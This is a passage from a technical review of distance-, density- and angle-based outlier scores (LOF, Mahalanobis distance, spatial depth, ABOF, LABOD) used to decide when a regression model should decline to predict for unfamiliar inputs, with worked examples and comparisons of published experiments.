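In the original units, a cut-off of 20 accepts the eight-bedroom home and refuses the ordinary one, because five extra bedrooms count no more than five extra square metres. After scaling, a cut-off of 5 does the opposite. The Mahalanobis distance is the same in any units, because C⁻¹ cancels the change. It also accounts for the tendency of larger homes to have more bedrooms, so the eight-bedroom home stands out even more.

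When features are scaled by their range, a single extreme training record can make unusual queries harder to detect. Hsieh rescaled each feature so that the training data ran from −1 to 1. In one of his datasets, on air pollution in Beijing, accumulated rainfall reached 51.1 mm in the training data and 223 mm in the test data. The test value therefore scaled to 7.73, far above the training maximum of 1. If the training data had included a single day with 223 mm, every other difference in rainfall would have shrunk by a factor of 4.4 (own calculation), and unusual queries would have been closer to the training records.

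The same would happen if the program included the queries when computing the scale. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) advises computing the minimum, maximum, mean and variance from the training data alone, then applying them to new inputs.

Features that are not numbers also need a distance. Lacasa and colleagues predict stress at points in aircraft fuselages, and one of their features is the stringer (a lengthwise stiffener) nearest to the point. Stringers are spaced around the fuselage's circumference, so numbering them in order would put the first and last far apart even though they are next to each other. Lacasa and colleagues therefore use the cosine and sine of the stringer's angle, which keeps those two close together.

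Scaling also does not identify which features matter, so differences in a feature that has no effect on the value still add to every distance. In their 2012 tutorial *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel simulated outliers that were unusual in only some of 100 features and warned that irrelevant features can mask an outlier.

### Clusters of unequal density and the local outlier factor

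Even with well-chosen units, one cut-off may not suit all the data. Suppose we add a sparser cluster at 100, 110, …, 200 to the records at 0, 1, …, 10. With k = 3, the third-neighbour distance inside the sparse cluster is at least 10, so any cut-off below 10 refuses every query there. A cut-off of 10 accepts a few of them, but it also accepts queries as far out as 18, which is 8 units past the edge of a cluster whose records are 1 unit apart.

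Breunig and colleagues make the same argument with 502 points in two dimensions: a sparse cluster of 400, a dense cluster of 100 and two outliers. One outlier lies just outside the dense cluster, closer to it than the points of the sparse cluster are to one another. They show that any radius and count that mark this point as an outlier also mark points of the sparse cluster.

Their remedy, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. For a query q, the calculation has four steps:

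1. For every record o, find dₖ(o), the distance to its kth nearest other record.
2. For each neighbour o of the query, take the "reachability distance" r(q, o) = max{dₖ(o), d(q, o)}. The maximum keeps small random differences between nearby points from affecting the score.
3. Compute the local density ℓ(q), which is 1 divided by the mean of these reachability distances. Compute ℓ(o) for each neighbour in the same way.
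4. Average the ratios ℓ(o)/ℓ(q) over the neighbours. The result is LOF(q).

An LOF score near 1 means the query's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', and a score well above 1 means they are sparser. In the two-cluster example, a query at 15 has a third-neighbour distance of 7 and a query at 150 has one of 10, so any distance cut-off that refuses the first also refuses the second. Their LOF scores are 2.60 and 1.00 (own calculations), so an LOF cut-off of 2 refuses only the first.

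A test on 375 players in the German football league shows what "local" means. Breunig and colleagues described each player by games played, goals per game and position. The third-highest LOF, 1.67, belonged to Hans-Jörg Butt, the only goalkeeper to score. His seven goals would have been unremarkable for a forward.

No single LOF value marks an outlier in every dataset. The highest score among the footballers was 1.87, whereas one test on ice hockey players produced 6.0. Zimek and colleagues question the rule that an outlier's LOF is much greater than 1.

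LOF also depends on k. When k is below 10, some points can score well above 1 even if the data is uniformly distributed. Breunig and colleagues recommend computing LOF for a range of k, starting between 10 and 20, and using the highest score. The range also determines how large a group must be to count as a cluster. In one of their examples, with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, the points in the group of 35 become outliers only when k reaches 45.

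With small k, LOF can also understate a gap. In the example without the records at 4, 5 and 6, the third-neighbour distance of the query at 5 is three times that of the query at 9, but its LOF is only 1.21, compared with 0.92 (own calculations). The LOF stays low because the query is compared with the records beside the gap, which have sparse surroundings themselves.

Regression data often include repeated measurements at the same input. If a record's input has k or more exact duplicates, the record's reachability distances can all be zero, which makes its density infinite. To avoid this, Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions.

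Computing LOF for all the records requires a neighbour search for each, and without an index these searches together take time proportional to n². If the program stores each record's dₖ(o) and ℓ(o), a new query needs only one search and a few divisions.

LOF measures how unusual a query is for its surroundings, not how wrong the estimate may be. Suppose the true function in the two-cluster example is y = x. At 15 the estimate is 9, which is 6 too low, and LOF is 2.60. At 200, the edge of the sparse cluster, the estimate is 190, which is 10 too low, but LOF is only 1.01 (own calculations). With a LOF cut-off of 2, the method would refuse the query at 15 and answer the one at 200, even though the error at 200 is larger. The mean distances, 6 and 10, rank the two queries correctly by error.

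If the function changes about equally fast everywhere, absolute distance is a better guide to the error than LOF. LOF is better when the records are denser where the function changes quickly, because the same distance then tends to mean a larger error in dense regions. LOF also suits a program meant to recognise unfamiliar queries, regardless of the error on them.

### How the scores compare on known anomalies

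Gu and colleagues tested several of these scores on more than 20,000 synthetic datasets with known anomalies. They counted a score as failing on a dataset if it did not rank the anomalies clearly better than chance. By their main measure, the mean distance failed on 56% of the datasets, the kth-neighbour distance on 58% and LOF on 60%. The best method, isolation forest, which separates points by random splits, failed on 55%.

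On 23 real datasets, all the methods performed about equally well except LOF, which did worse. Results on six other datasets were more mixed. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal point. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Features | kth-neighbour distance | Mean distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
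| cancer | 30 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ionosphere | 33 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| madelon | 500 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| isolet | 617 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| letter | 617 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| gisette | 4,970 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The mean distance did at least as well as the kth-neighbour distance on all six of these datasets, and LOF did best only on three of the four datasets with hundreds of features or more. These results favour the mean distance as a default when there are few features. However, the tests mixed anomalies in with the data, whereas a regression program compares each query with records assumed to be sound. The tests also measured how well the scores found anomalies, not how well they predicted regression errors.

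### A check for aircraft stress models

Lacasa and colleagues developed a distance check for neural networks that predict whether parts of a fuselage might fail. The networks use 26 features, including loads and the position on the fuselage, to predict six "reserve factors", one for each way a panel can fail. Each factor ranges from 0 (extreme risk) to 5 (very low risk).

The check, called the voxel tesselation and proximity method, tests whether the data have been divided sensibly into a training set and a test set. The first of its two parts groups the training points by their categorical features, such as the position on the fuselage. Each combination of categories forms a "voxel", and there were about 800 voxels. Test points whose combination never occurs in the training set go into a residual voxel. If more than 5% of the test points end up there, the split fails. Otherwise, a chi-squared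 test compares how the two sets are distributed over the voxels.

The second part works within each voxel:

1. Find the distance from each training point to its nearest fellow training point, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these distances.
2. Find the distance from each test point to its nearest training point.
3. Call the test point valid if its distance lies between the two percentiles, isolated if it is above the upper one, and too close to the training data if it is below the lower one.

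The split passes if at least 95% of the test points are valid, as they were in the aircraft data. This requirement is strict, because about 5% of the test points should fall outside the limits even if the training and test points come from the same distribution. Even a perfect split would therefore be borderline.

With some changes, the method could serve as a refusal rule for live queries. The program would refuse a query from an empty voxel, or one farther from its nearest record than the voxel's 97.5th percentile. The lower limit catches test points so similar to the training data that they make a model look better than it is. The program would have to drop this limit, because a live query should not be refused for being close to a record. In the running example, neighbouring records are 1 unit apart and every query between 0 and 10 is within 0.5 of a record, so the lower limit would reject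 all of those queries.

Because each voxel has its own limits, this rule would adjust for differences in density between voxels, much as LOF does between clusters. It also wouldn't need a defined distance between categories. But it relies on the nearest record alone, so a stray record could still lead to a wrong decision. In a voxel with fewer than about 40 records, the 97.5th percentile depends almost entirely on the most isolated record.

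Passing the check did not rule out large errors. For one failure mode, the network's predictions matched the true values almost perfectly overall (R² = 0.999), but a few errors were far larger than a normal distribution would predict, and some dangerously understated the risk of failure. Lacasa and colleagues do not report whether these errors were more common among isolated points, so the study does not show how well the distance limits predict error.

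### Applicability domains for molecules and materials

Chemists use the same scores to define a model's applicability domain, the region where its predictions are reliable. Grasselli and colleagues describe a method by Schultz and colleagues that estimates the density of the training data around each new material and sets the cut-off automatically. Chemical groups that chemists consider unrelated were very dissimilar on this measure. Prediction errors tended to be larger for materials in sparser regions, and the model's own uncertainty estimates were less reliable there.

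Lacasa and colleagues suggest defining the domain more directly, by training a classifier to recognise inputs on which the error exceeds a tolerance. The classifier can learn where the function is hard to predict, which distance alone cannot show. But it needs examples of large errors, which are usually rare. It also has no examples from regions without data, so it may be least reliable where a distance test works best.

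For models of atoms and molecules, Grasselli and colleagues also discuss the density estimate of Zeni and colleagues. That estimate uses a k that varies from query to query, so it no longer ranks queries in the same order as the distance to the kth neighbour with k fixed.

The volume V in the formula also depends on the dimension chosen. Zeni and colleagues use the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the data vary, instead of the number of features. The choice matters because doubling the distance to the kth neighbour halves the density in one dimension but divides it by 1,024 in ten. The resulting density agreed well with another warning sign, the disagreement among several models trained on different parts of the data.

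In chemistry, every distance score fails on "activity cliffs", which are pairs of molecules with very similar structures but very different properties. A query molecule can have close neighbours whose properties differ greatly from its own, and so get a poor estimate. In the error bound, D is small but L is very large. Grasselli and colleagues suggest learning new features that place such molecules far apart.

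### Distances between learned features

Learned features usually come from a neural network, which turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before making its prediction. A program can measure distances between embeddings instead of between the original inputs. This may solve part of the scaling problem, because training tends to emphasise differences that affect the prediction.

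Grasselli and colleagues show that one standard estimate of a network's uncertainty is already a distance of this kind. If f is the embedding of the query in the network's last layer and F is the matrix of the training embeddings, the variance of the prediction is approximately

σ² = α² fᵀ(FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹f.

Apart from the term ς²I and the constant α², this is a squared Mahalanobis distance. The small term ς²I keeps the calculation stable, and the user sets α² by comparing the estimates with actual errors on separate data. The distance part contains no recorded values, so noise near a query affects it only through what the network has learned.

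Two studies in the review examine density models for atomistic networks. Zhu and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the embeddings of the NequIP network. Inputs in low-density regions tended to have more uncertain predictions, so the two warning signs agree, but this doesn't show that either one predicts the error. Tan and colleagues compared several uncertainty methods on data ranging from familiar molecules to silica glass outside the training domain. Mixture models did relatively well outside the domain, but no method was best on all the data, and ensembles of several networks were more reliable overall.

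Both studies used fitted densities rather than distances to individual neighbours, so they support neighbour tests on embeddings only indirectly. Such tests can also miss unusual queries that distances between the original inputs could detect, because a network can learn to ignore a feature that never mattered in the training data. If a query is unusual only in that feature, its embedding may be close to those of ordinary records.

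## Tests based on the angles between neighbours

Distance scores ignore the direction of the records from the query. In the running example, a query at x = 8.8 has nine records below it and two above, while a query at x = 20 has all eleven below it. Similarly, with several features, a point inside the data has records in all directions, while a point far outside has them in roughly one direction. An angle test turns this difference into a score.

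### Resultant length

The simplest such score uses unit vectors, which have length 1 and record only a direction. The program takes the unit vector from the query to each record, averages them, and measures the length of the average:

R(q) = |(1/n) Σ eᵢ|, where eᵢ = (xᵢ − q)/|xᵢ − q|.

This resultant length, R, is 0 when the records surround the query evenly, because opposite vectors cancel, and 1 when they all lie in exactly the same direction. With one feature, every unit vector is +1 or −1, and R is the difference between the numbers of records above and below the query, divided by n. R is 7/11 = 0.64 at x = 8.8, and 1 at both x = 20 and x = 1000.

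In an example with two features, four records lie at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). For a query at the centre, the four unit vectors cancel, so R is 0. For a query at (1.5, 0), just outside the right-hand side, the vertical parts cancel but the horizontal parts all point left. They are −0.45 for the two near corners and −0.93 for the two far ones, so R is 0.69.

The angles between pairs of records give a related score. Four records form six pairs, and the cosine of the angle that a pair makes at the query is 1 if both records lie in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Far from the data, all the cosines are close to 1 and their variance is tiny (own calculations):

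| Query | Resultant length | Mean cosine | Variance of the cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.33 | 0.222 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.247 |
| (10, 0) | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The variance does not fall steadily. It is slightly higher at (1.5, 0), outside the square, than at the centre, so it separates distant queries from the rest but can misplace nearby ones. The resultant length rises at each step. It depends only on the mean cosine c̄, because squaring the sum of the unit vectors gives

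R² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c̄.

A program can therefore compute R in a single pass over the records, without forming any pairs.

Once a query is well outside the data, R hardly changes with distance. It is 0.995 at (10, 0) and 0.99995 at (100, 0), so it can show that a query is outside the data but is a poor measure of how far.

### Depth

Statisticians use the same quantity to measure how central a point is. In *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth*, Vardi and Zhang start from the L1-median, the point with the smallest total distance to the records. They measure how central any other point is by how many extra records would have to be placed there to make it the L1-median.

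The answer is nR. Moving the warehouse a short way from q shortens the total distance to the existing customers by at most nR per unit moved, while each customer at q adds one unit. The move stops paying once there are nR customers at q. In the square example, it would take 2.75 extra records at (1.5, 0) to make that point the median, and 3.98 at (10, 0) (own calculations). Vardi and Zhang define the L1 depth as 1 minus this number as a share of the existing records, so for a query that does not coincide with a record,

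depth(q) = 1 − R(q).

The depth is 1 at the median and tends to 0 far away. Other authors call it spatial depth.

Multiplying all features by the same number leaves R unchanged, but rescaling a single feature changes the directions and therefore R. To remove this dependence, Vardi and Zhang suggest first transforming the data with a robust estimate of the data's covariance matrix, much as the Mahalanobis distance does.

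### An empty ring and a crowded edge

A test that uses only directions does not measure how close the records are. If twelve records are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 10, R at the centre is 0, the best possible score, although the nearest record is 10 units away. A query on the circle, midway between two adjacent records, is only 2.6 units from the nearest, but its R is 0.64 (own calculations). Any cut-off on R that accepts the query on the circle therefore also accepts the one at the centre. The variance of the cosines also ranks the two queries wrongly, with 0.45 at the centre and 0.33 on the circle.

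The mistake can lead to a large error. If the true function is x² + y², every record has the value 100, so any average of them is also 100. That estimate is right on the circle, but the true value at the centre is 0.

Chen, Dang and colleagues show this failure on ring-shaped and half-moon-shaped data in *Outlier Detection with the Kernelized Spatial Depth Function*. They attribute it to every record contributing equally to the depth, however far away it is. They instead map the inputs into another space and compute the depth there, using a kernel, which is a function that gives the inner products in that space. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − y|²/σ²), inputs much farther apart than σ are almost perpendicular after the mapping, so only nearby records can make much difference to the score.

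For the twelve records and σ = 5, the resultant length in the new space is 0.69 for the query on the circle and 0.75 at the centre. The centre now scores almost as high as an infinitely distant query, which would score 0.76 (own calculations). However, the gap between 0.69 and 0.75 is narrow, and the user has to choose σ, which sets a distance scale just as a radius does.

The test can also refuse ordinary queries at the edge of the data, because they have records on only one side. With one feature, a query that has a share F of the records below it scores R = |2F − 1|. If queries come from the same distribution as the records, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is R. A cut-off of 0.9 then refuses about 10% of ordinary queries, and collecting more records does not reduce that share. With two features, a query on the rim of an evenly filled disc scores 0.85 (own calculation),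 which is higher than the 0.69 at (1.5, 0), a point outside its square.

For regression, some suspicion of the edge is justified. If the true function is close to linear around the query, with gradient g, the bias of a plain average is approximately

g · (1/k) Σ (xᵢ − q),

where the sum runs over the k neighbours. Neighbours on opposite sides cancel in this sum. If they are all at the same distance r, the length of the mean displacement is r times their resultant length, so the bias depends on both distance and direction. In the running example, the neighbours of x = 9 are balanced and the estimate is 0.67 too high. At x = 10 they are the same three records, now displaced by −1 on average, and the estimate is 18.3 too low.

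This argument is about the k neighbours, but R above uses all the records. Computing R from the neighbours alone makes it local but also noisy. If the k neighbours lie in independent random directions, the average of R² is 1/k, so a well-surrounded query typically has an R of around 0.58 with k = 3 and 0.14 with k = 50 (own calculations). An angle test therefore needs more neighbours than a prediction that averages only a few.

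### The angle-based outlier factor

Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek (2008), in *Angle-Based Outlier Detection in High-dimensional Data*, brought distance into the score directly. For a point A and two records B and C, let θ be the angle at A between the directions to B and C, and let |AB| and |AC| be the distances. Their angle-based outlier factor (ABOF) is computed in three steps:

1. For every pair of records, compute v = cos θ/(|AB||AC|).
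2. Give the pair the weight w = 1/(|AB||AC|), so that nearby pairs count for more.
3. Take the weighted variance of v over all pairs.

Low values mark outliers. Written out, a weighted variance is

ABOF(A) = Σ wv²/Σ w − (Σ wv/Σ w)².

The expanded formula printed in the paper differs from this in its first term, which has (wv)² in place of wv² and so squares the weight as well as the value. Multiplying all coordinates by s then multiplies the first term by s⁻⁶ but the second by s⁻⁴, so the terms' relative size depends on the units. The result can also be negative, which is impossible for a variance.

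This appears to be a misprint, judging by the code in ELKI, an open-source library of data-mining methods. ELKI's documentation page by Schubert and Schubert, *Class ABOD*, credits the original code to Matthias Schubert, who co-wrote the 2008 paper. The copy of that code on Hugging Face adds each pair to the variance with value v and weight w, without squaring the weight.

A third version comes from PyOD, a Python library for outlier detection. The source code by Zhao, in *Angle-based Outlier Detector (ABOD)*, computes the same v but takes its plain variance, with no weights. For the square, the three versions give (own calculations):

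| Query | Weighted variance (ELKI) | Formula as printed | Plain variance (PyOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| (10, 0) | 0.0000012 | −0.0001 | 0.0000012 |

All three versions rank (10, 0) last and (1.5, 0) above the centre, because (1.5, 0) is closer to two of the records. A cut-off tuned on one version should not be used with another. PyOD also reverses the sign of its output so that high scores mark outliers.

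### How much of ABOF is distance

The score seems to depend on distance more than Kriegel and colleagues suggest when they describe it as based mainly on angles, with distance as a minor influence. Multiplying all coordinates by s leaves every angle unchanged but divides v by s². The weights also change, but this has no effect because the formula divides by their sum. The weighted variance is therefore divided by s⁴, so switching from metres to centimetres divides every score by 100 million.

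A uniform change of units leaves the ranking of points within a dataset unchanged but makes any fixed cut-off meaningless. Differences in spacing within the data, however, can change the ranking. If the square were ten times larger, with corners at (±10, ±10), its centre would score 0.0000056, only about five times the score of the query at (10, 0) beside the small square, even though the centre is surrounded on all sides. A sparse cluster can therefore look suspicious for the same reason as under a single distance cut-off, which is the problem LOF addresses.

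Far from the data, the angles hardly affect ABOF. Replacing every cosine at (10, 0) with 1, which removes all information about the angles, changes ABOF only from 0.0000012 to 0.0000014 (own calculation). The variation between pairs comes mainly from the product of the distances. At a large distance t from the data, the variance of the plain cosines falls roughly as t⁻⁴, but ABOF usually falls as t⁻⁶.

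In the ring example, a test that uses only angles fails, but ABOF succeeds because it also weights by distance. Lower ABOF values are more suspicious, and ABOF is 0.000045 at the centre and 0.0032 on the circle, a difference of about 70 times (own calculations).

The weighting also allows one stray record to distort ABOF, just as one can distort the distance to the nearest record. This happens because v and w become very large as a query approaches any record. Adding a stray record at (10, 0.01) to the square raises the ABOF of the query at (10, 0) from 0.0000012 to 1.1, about twenty times the score of the centre, but lowers the query's resultant length only from 0.995 to 0.82 (own calculations). If the query coincides with a record, v is undefined, and both ELKI and PyOD skip that record.

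### Scoring one new query

Kriegel and colleagues designed ABOF to rank the points of a fixed dataset. A refusal rule instead treats the query as A, takes all pairs of stored records as B and C, and compares the resulting ABOF with a cut-off. Zhao's code supports this use by storing the records and scoring new points against them without adding those points to the data.

The direct calculation is slow because one query against n records involves n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 12.5 million for 5,000 records. Scoring every record against all the others takes time proportional to n³.

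The usual shortcut is FastABOD, which uses only the pairs among the k nearest neighbours. Scoring a whole dataset then takes time proportional to n² + nk², and a single query needs one neighbour search and about k²/2 pairs. PyOD uses FastABOD by default, with five neighbours. Schubert and Zimek (2019) note in *ELKI* that k must be at least 3, because two neighbours form only one angle and the variance of a single number is zero. With k = 3, the variance is calculated from only three numbers, so the k used for the regression may be too small for this test.

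Kriegel and colleagues also propose LB-ABOD, which finds the l most extreme points in a dataset without computing every exact score:

1. For each point, compute a lower bound on its ABOF from its k nearest neighbours, assuming the least favourable angles for all other pairs.
2. Sort the points by this bound, lowest first.
3. Compute the exact ABOF of the first l points and keep them as the provisional result.
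4. Work down the list, replacing a point in the result whenever a new one has a lower exact score.
5. Stop when the next bound is higher than every score in the result.

Schubert and Zimek point out that only the scores of the top outliers are exact. For live queries, a program could use a valid lower bound differently, accepting a query at once if the bound is already above the cut-off. An implementer should derive the bound from the definition of ABOF, because the printed formula for the unseen pairs has cubes of the distances where it should have squares. When distances exceed 1, this can make the supposed lower bound too high.

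In fact, the exact score does not require a loop over pairs. To speed up LB-ABOD, Kriegel and colleagues observe that the sum of the weights over all pairs can be computed from a sum over single records. The same trick works for the other two sums (own derivation). With aᵢ = 1/|xᵢ − q| and the unit vectors eᵢ from before, summing over ordered pairs of different records gives

- Σ w = (Σ aᵢ)² − Σ aᵢ²,
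- Σ wv = |Σ aᵢ²eᵢ|² − Σ aᵢ⁴, and
- Σ wv² = ‖Σ aᵢ³eᵢeᵢᵀ‖² − Σ aᵢ⁶,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The program needs one pass over the records, and the work per record grows with the square of the number of features. For 5,000 records with 25 features, this means about 3 million multiplications per query instead of about 300 million. The subtractions can lose precision when one record is extremely close to the query.

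The resultant length is cheaper still, since its work per record grows only in proportion to the number of features.

### The 2008 experiments

Kriegel and colleagues tested ABOF on artificial data, because it is seldom certain which points in real data are outliers. They drew ordinary points from a mixture of five Gaussian clusters with random means and variances, then added ten outliers drawn uniformly from the whole space. The datasets had 25, 50 or 100 dimensions. They compared ABOF with LOF, using neighbourhood sizes from 10 to 25 for LOF. FastABOD used a tenth of the data as neighbours.

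| Dimensions | 1,000 points | 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ABOF clearly best, but no method found all ten outliers easily | All three methods comparable |
| 50 | ABOF ranked all ten outliers within the top 11 | ABOF ranked five outliers first, then mixed in some ordinary points |
| 100 | ABOF ranked all ten outliers first | ABOF ranked all ten outliers first |

LOF did very badly at 50 dimensions and clearly worse than ABOF at 100. At 100 dimensions FastABOD made only one mistake on the larger dataset, but on the smaller one it was worse than even LOF at finding the last outliers. Kriegel and colleagues consider FastABOD unsuitable for high-dimensional data because it uses distances to choose the neighbours.

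ABOF did well in this experiment, but the results do not show that angles were the reason. Each dataset was generated independently, and the authors warn that its difficulty depended partly on chance, so the rows of the table cannot be compared with one another. More importantly, the experiment compared ABOF only with LOF. Outliers scattered uniformly through a 100-dimensional space will mostly be far from all five clusters, so the plain distance to the kth neighbour might have found them too. Since ABOF also depends strongly on distance, the experiment cannot show whether its success came from angles or distances. A separate analysis is needed to determine whether adding features degrades angles less than distances.

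Computing ABOF directly for 5,000 points in 25 dimensions took more than eight hours, or nearly six seconds per point, and a run with 10,000 points had not finished after 24 hours. LB-ABOD found the top 100 outliers among 5,000 points up to 120 times faster. Its speed depended on the number of neighbours used to compute the bound. In a dataset of 1,000 points, using 80 neighbours gave such a loose bound that the program had to compute every exact score.

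Kriegel and colleagues also ranked the outlines of objects in 8,674 photographs, with each outline described by 200 numbers. ABOF and LOF ranked the same three shapes as the strangest, all of them menorahs. ABOF ranked more menorahs next, while LOF ranked shapes that are more common, such as dollar bills and sunflowers. This is suggestive, but there was no list of true outliers to check the rankings against.

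In a last test, on a table of animals, they explained each outlier by its difference from the most similar record. The scorpion differed from its most similar record, the termite, in having a tail, venom and eight legs instead of six. A program that refuses a query could give the user the same kind of explanation, whichever test it uses, because the explanation requires only the nearest record.

### Faster and more local versions

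*A Near-linear Time Approximation Algorithm for Angle-based Outlier Detection* (Pham and Pagh, 2012) reduces the running time from cubic to nearly linear in n by using random projections to estimate an angle-based factor for every point. This factor is the variance of the angles themselves, without distance weights.

The method projects all the points onto a line in a random direction. Two points whose directions from A differ by an angle θ land on opposite sides of A with probability θ/π. Sorting the projections therefore shows how many pairs each point separates, and averaging over many lines gives the mean angle. Estimating the variance takes a further approximation. A program could store the sorted projections and place a new query on each line by binary search. However, the factor ignores distance, so a query at the centre of the empty ring would still look safe.

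Another problem is that the angles vary widely for a query between two clusters, even if it is far from both, because it has records on opposite sides. *Localized angle-based unsupervised outlier detection* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a local version called LABOD. For each point, LABOD collects an "influence set" of the point's k nearest neighbours and every record that has the point among its own k nearest. It then finds the direction from the point to the mean of this set and computes the variance of the cosines between that direction and the directions to the set's members. This requires one angle per member instead of one per pair.

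On two well-separated Gaussian clusters with known outliers, the AUC was 0.73 for exact ABOF, 0.95 for FastABOD and 0.97 for LABOD, so most of the improvement came from restricting the calculation to neighbours, which FastABOD already does. On six real datasets, LABOD beat FastABOD every time. Exact ABOF beat LABOD on two of them, by 0.92 to 0.82 on the Shuttle data and by 1.00 to 0.82 on the heart disease data. LABOD was much faster than both, taking 3.5 seconds on 4,839 records, compared with about 27 minutes for FastABOD and 55 minutes for exact ABOF.

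Zheng and colleagues are inconsistent about which scores mark outliers. In their diagrams and explanation, outliers have a low variance, but their algorithm sorts the scores from high to low and reports the top ones as outliers. Anyone implementing LABOD should check whether high or low scores mark outliers, using data with known outliers.

A refusal rule based on LABOD would also need a separate distance test. The LABOD score uses no distances once the influence set is chosen, so a query just off the centre of the empty ring, with all twelve records as neighbours, would have widely spread cosines and be accepted as an ordinary point. At the exact centre, the mean of the neighbours equals the query, so the score is undefined.

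## How both tests behave in high dimension

The experiments by Kriegel and colleagues did not settle whether adding features degrades the angle test less than the distance test. A short calculation shows that when the records form a single cluster, the typical distance and the typical angle both depend on one number, the query's distance from the cluster's mean. Adding features therefore affects both tests alike, and mainly harms them when the query is not unusual in those features.

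### When distances become nearly equal

In 1999 Beyer, Goldstein, Ramakrishnan and Shaft asked when a nearest neighbour is still meaningfully nearer than the other records. Zimek and colleagues state their theorem for data whose number of features, d, keeps growing. Let ‖X‖ be the distance from a query at the origin to a random record, and let Dmin and Dmax be the distances to the nearest and farthest records. Then

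if Var(‖X‖ / E‖X‖) → 0 as d → ∞, then (Dmax − Dmin)/Dmin → 0.

If the spread of the distances becomes negligible compared with their average, the farthest record is hardly farther away than the nearest.

The condition holds, for example, when the features are independent and identically distributed with finite fourth moments. The squared distance is then a sum of d independent terms, so its mean grows in proportion to d and its standard deviation only in proportion to √d. The condition fails when the features are all copies of one another. Every distance is then √d times the distance in a single feature, so the contrast between near and far does not change as d grows.

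Even when the theorem applies, the absolute spread of the distances does not shrink as d grows. For normal features with standard deviation 1, the distances from an ordinary query to the records have a standard deviation of about 0.87 whether d is 100 or 10,000, while their average rises from 14 to 141. With 1,000 records, (Dmax − Dmin)/Dmin therefore falls from about 0.5 to 0.04 (own calculations).

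High dimension is a problem for the estimate as well as for the test. At d = 100, the nearest of the 1,000 records is about 11 units from the query, which is 80% of the average distance. If the value depends on all the features, an average over such neighbours is barely local, and few queries will have k neighbours within Chen and Shah's critical distance.

### One quantity behind distances and angles

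Suppose the features are independent, each with variance σ², and let μ be the records' mean. Let R now stand for the query's distance from μ, not for the resultant length. For a record x,

|x − q|² = |x − μ|² + |q − μ|² − 2(x − μ)·(q − μ).

The first term averages dσ², the second is R², and the third averages zero. The typical squared distance is therefore

R² + dσ².

For the angle between two records x and y, the program needs the inner product (x − q)·(y − q). This equals R² plus three terms that average zero, because the two records deviate from the mean independently. Dividing by the two distances gives the typical cosine,

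R²/(R² + dσ²).

The approximation is good when d is large, because the distances are then nearly equal.

An ordinary query, drawn from the same distribution as the records, has R² close to dσ². The cosine is then about 1/2, so pairs of records typically form an angle of about 60 degrees at the query. For a query 2σ from the mean in every feature, R² is 4dσ². The cosine rises to about 4/5, an angle of about 37 degrees, and the records are typically √(5/2) ≈ 1.58 times as far away as they are from an ordinary query.

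If D² is the typical squared distance, the cosine can also be written as 1 − dσ²/D². The mean angle is thus the distance in another form, and any cut-off on one corresponds to a cut-off on the other. The variance of the cosines behaves in the same way. For normal features and large d, it is approximately

(1 + 4r + 2r²) / (d(1 + r)⁴), where r = R²/(dσ²)

(own derivation). It falls steadily as R grows, from 0.44/d for the ordinary query to 0.08/d for the displaced one.

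With many records, the resultant length is approximately the square root of the mean cosine, which gives 0.71 for an ordinary query and 0.89 for the displaced one (own calculations). A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore refuse most ordinary queries here, though it might look lenient in two dimensions.

When the data form several clusters, angles can make a distant query look safe even when a distance test can detect it. For example, suppose two equal clusters have 100 features, σ = 1 and centres 40 units apart. A query midway between the centres is 1.58 times as far from its neighbours as an ordinary query is from records in its own cluster, so a distance test can detect it. But because the midway query has records on opposite sides, its cosines have a variance of 0.64, compared with about 0.10 for an ordinary query. ABOF gives more weight to nearby records, but it is still about twice as high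 for the midway query and so ranks it as safer than the ordinary one (own calculations).

### How irrelevant features hide a query

The query at 2σ in every feature is easy to detect because each feature adds to the evidence. With σ = 1, R² for ordinary queries has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). At d = 100, ordinary queries have R² of 100 ± 14, whereas the displaced query has R² = 400, 21 standard deviations above the mean.

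Now suppose the query is 2σ from the mean in only 5 of the 100 features and ordinary in the other 95. Its R² is typically 5 × 4 + 95 = 115. The angle is about 58 degrees instead of 60, and the distance is 4% greater. About one ordinary query in seven has an R² at least this large. The table shows what happens to the same five displaced features as the total number grows (own calculations):

| Features in total | Distance relative to an ordinary query | Typical angle | R² above average, in standard deviations | The same, if every feature is displaced |
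|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.58 | 37° | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 1.17 | 50° | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 58° | 1.1 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1.004 | 59.8° | 0.3 | 67 |

The last two columns have the same number of features in each row, but one rises down the table while the other falls. Adding features therefore hides an outlier only when the query is ordinary in them, because such features add random variation to R² without adding evidence. To stand out by three standard deviations, a query must be displaced by 2σ in about √(2d) of its d features, which is 14 out of 100 or 45 out of 1,000.

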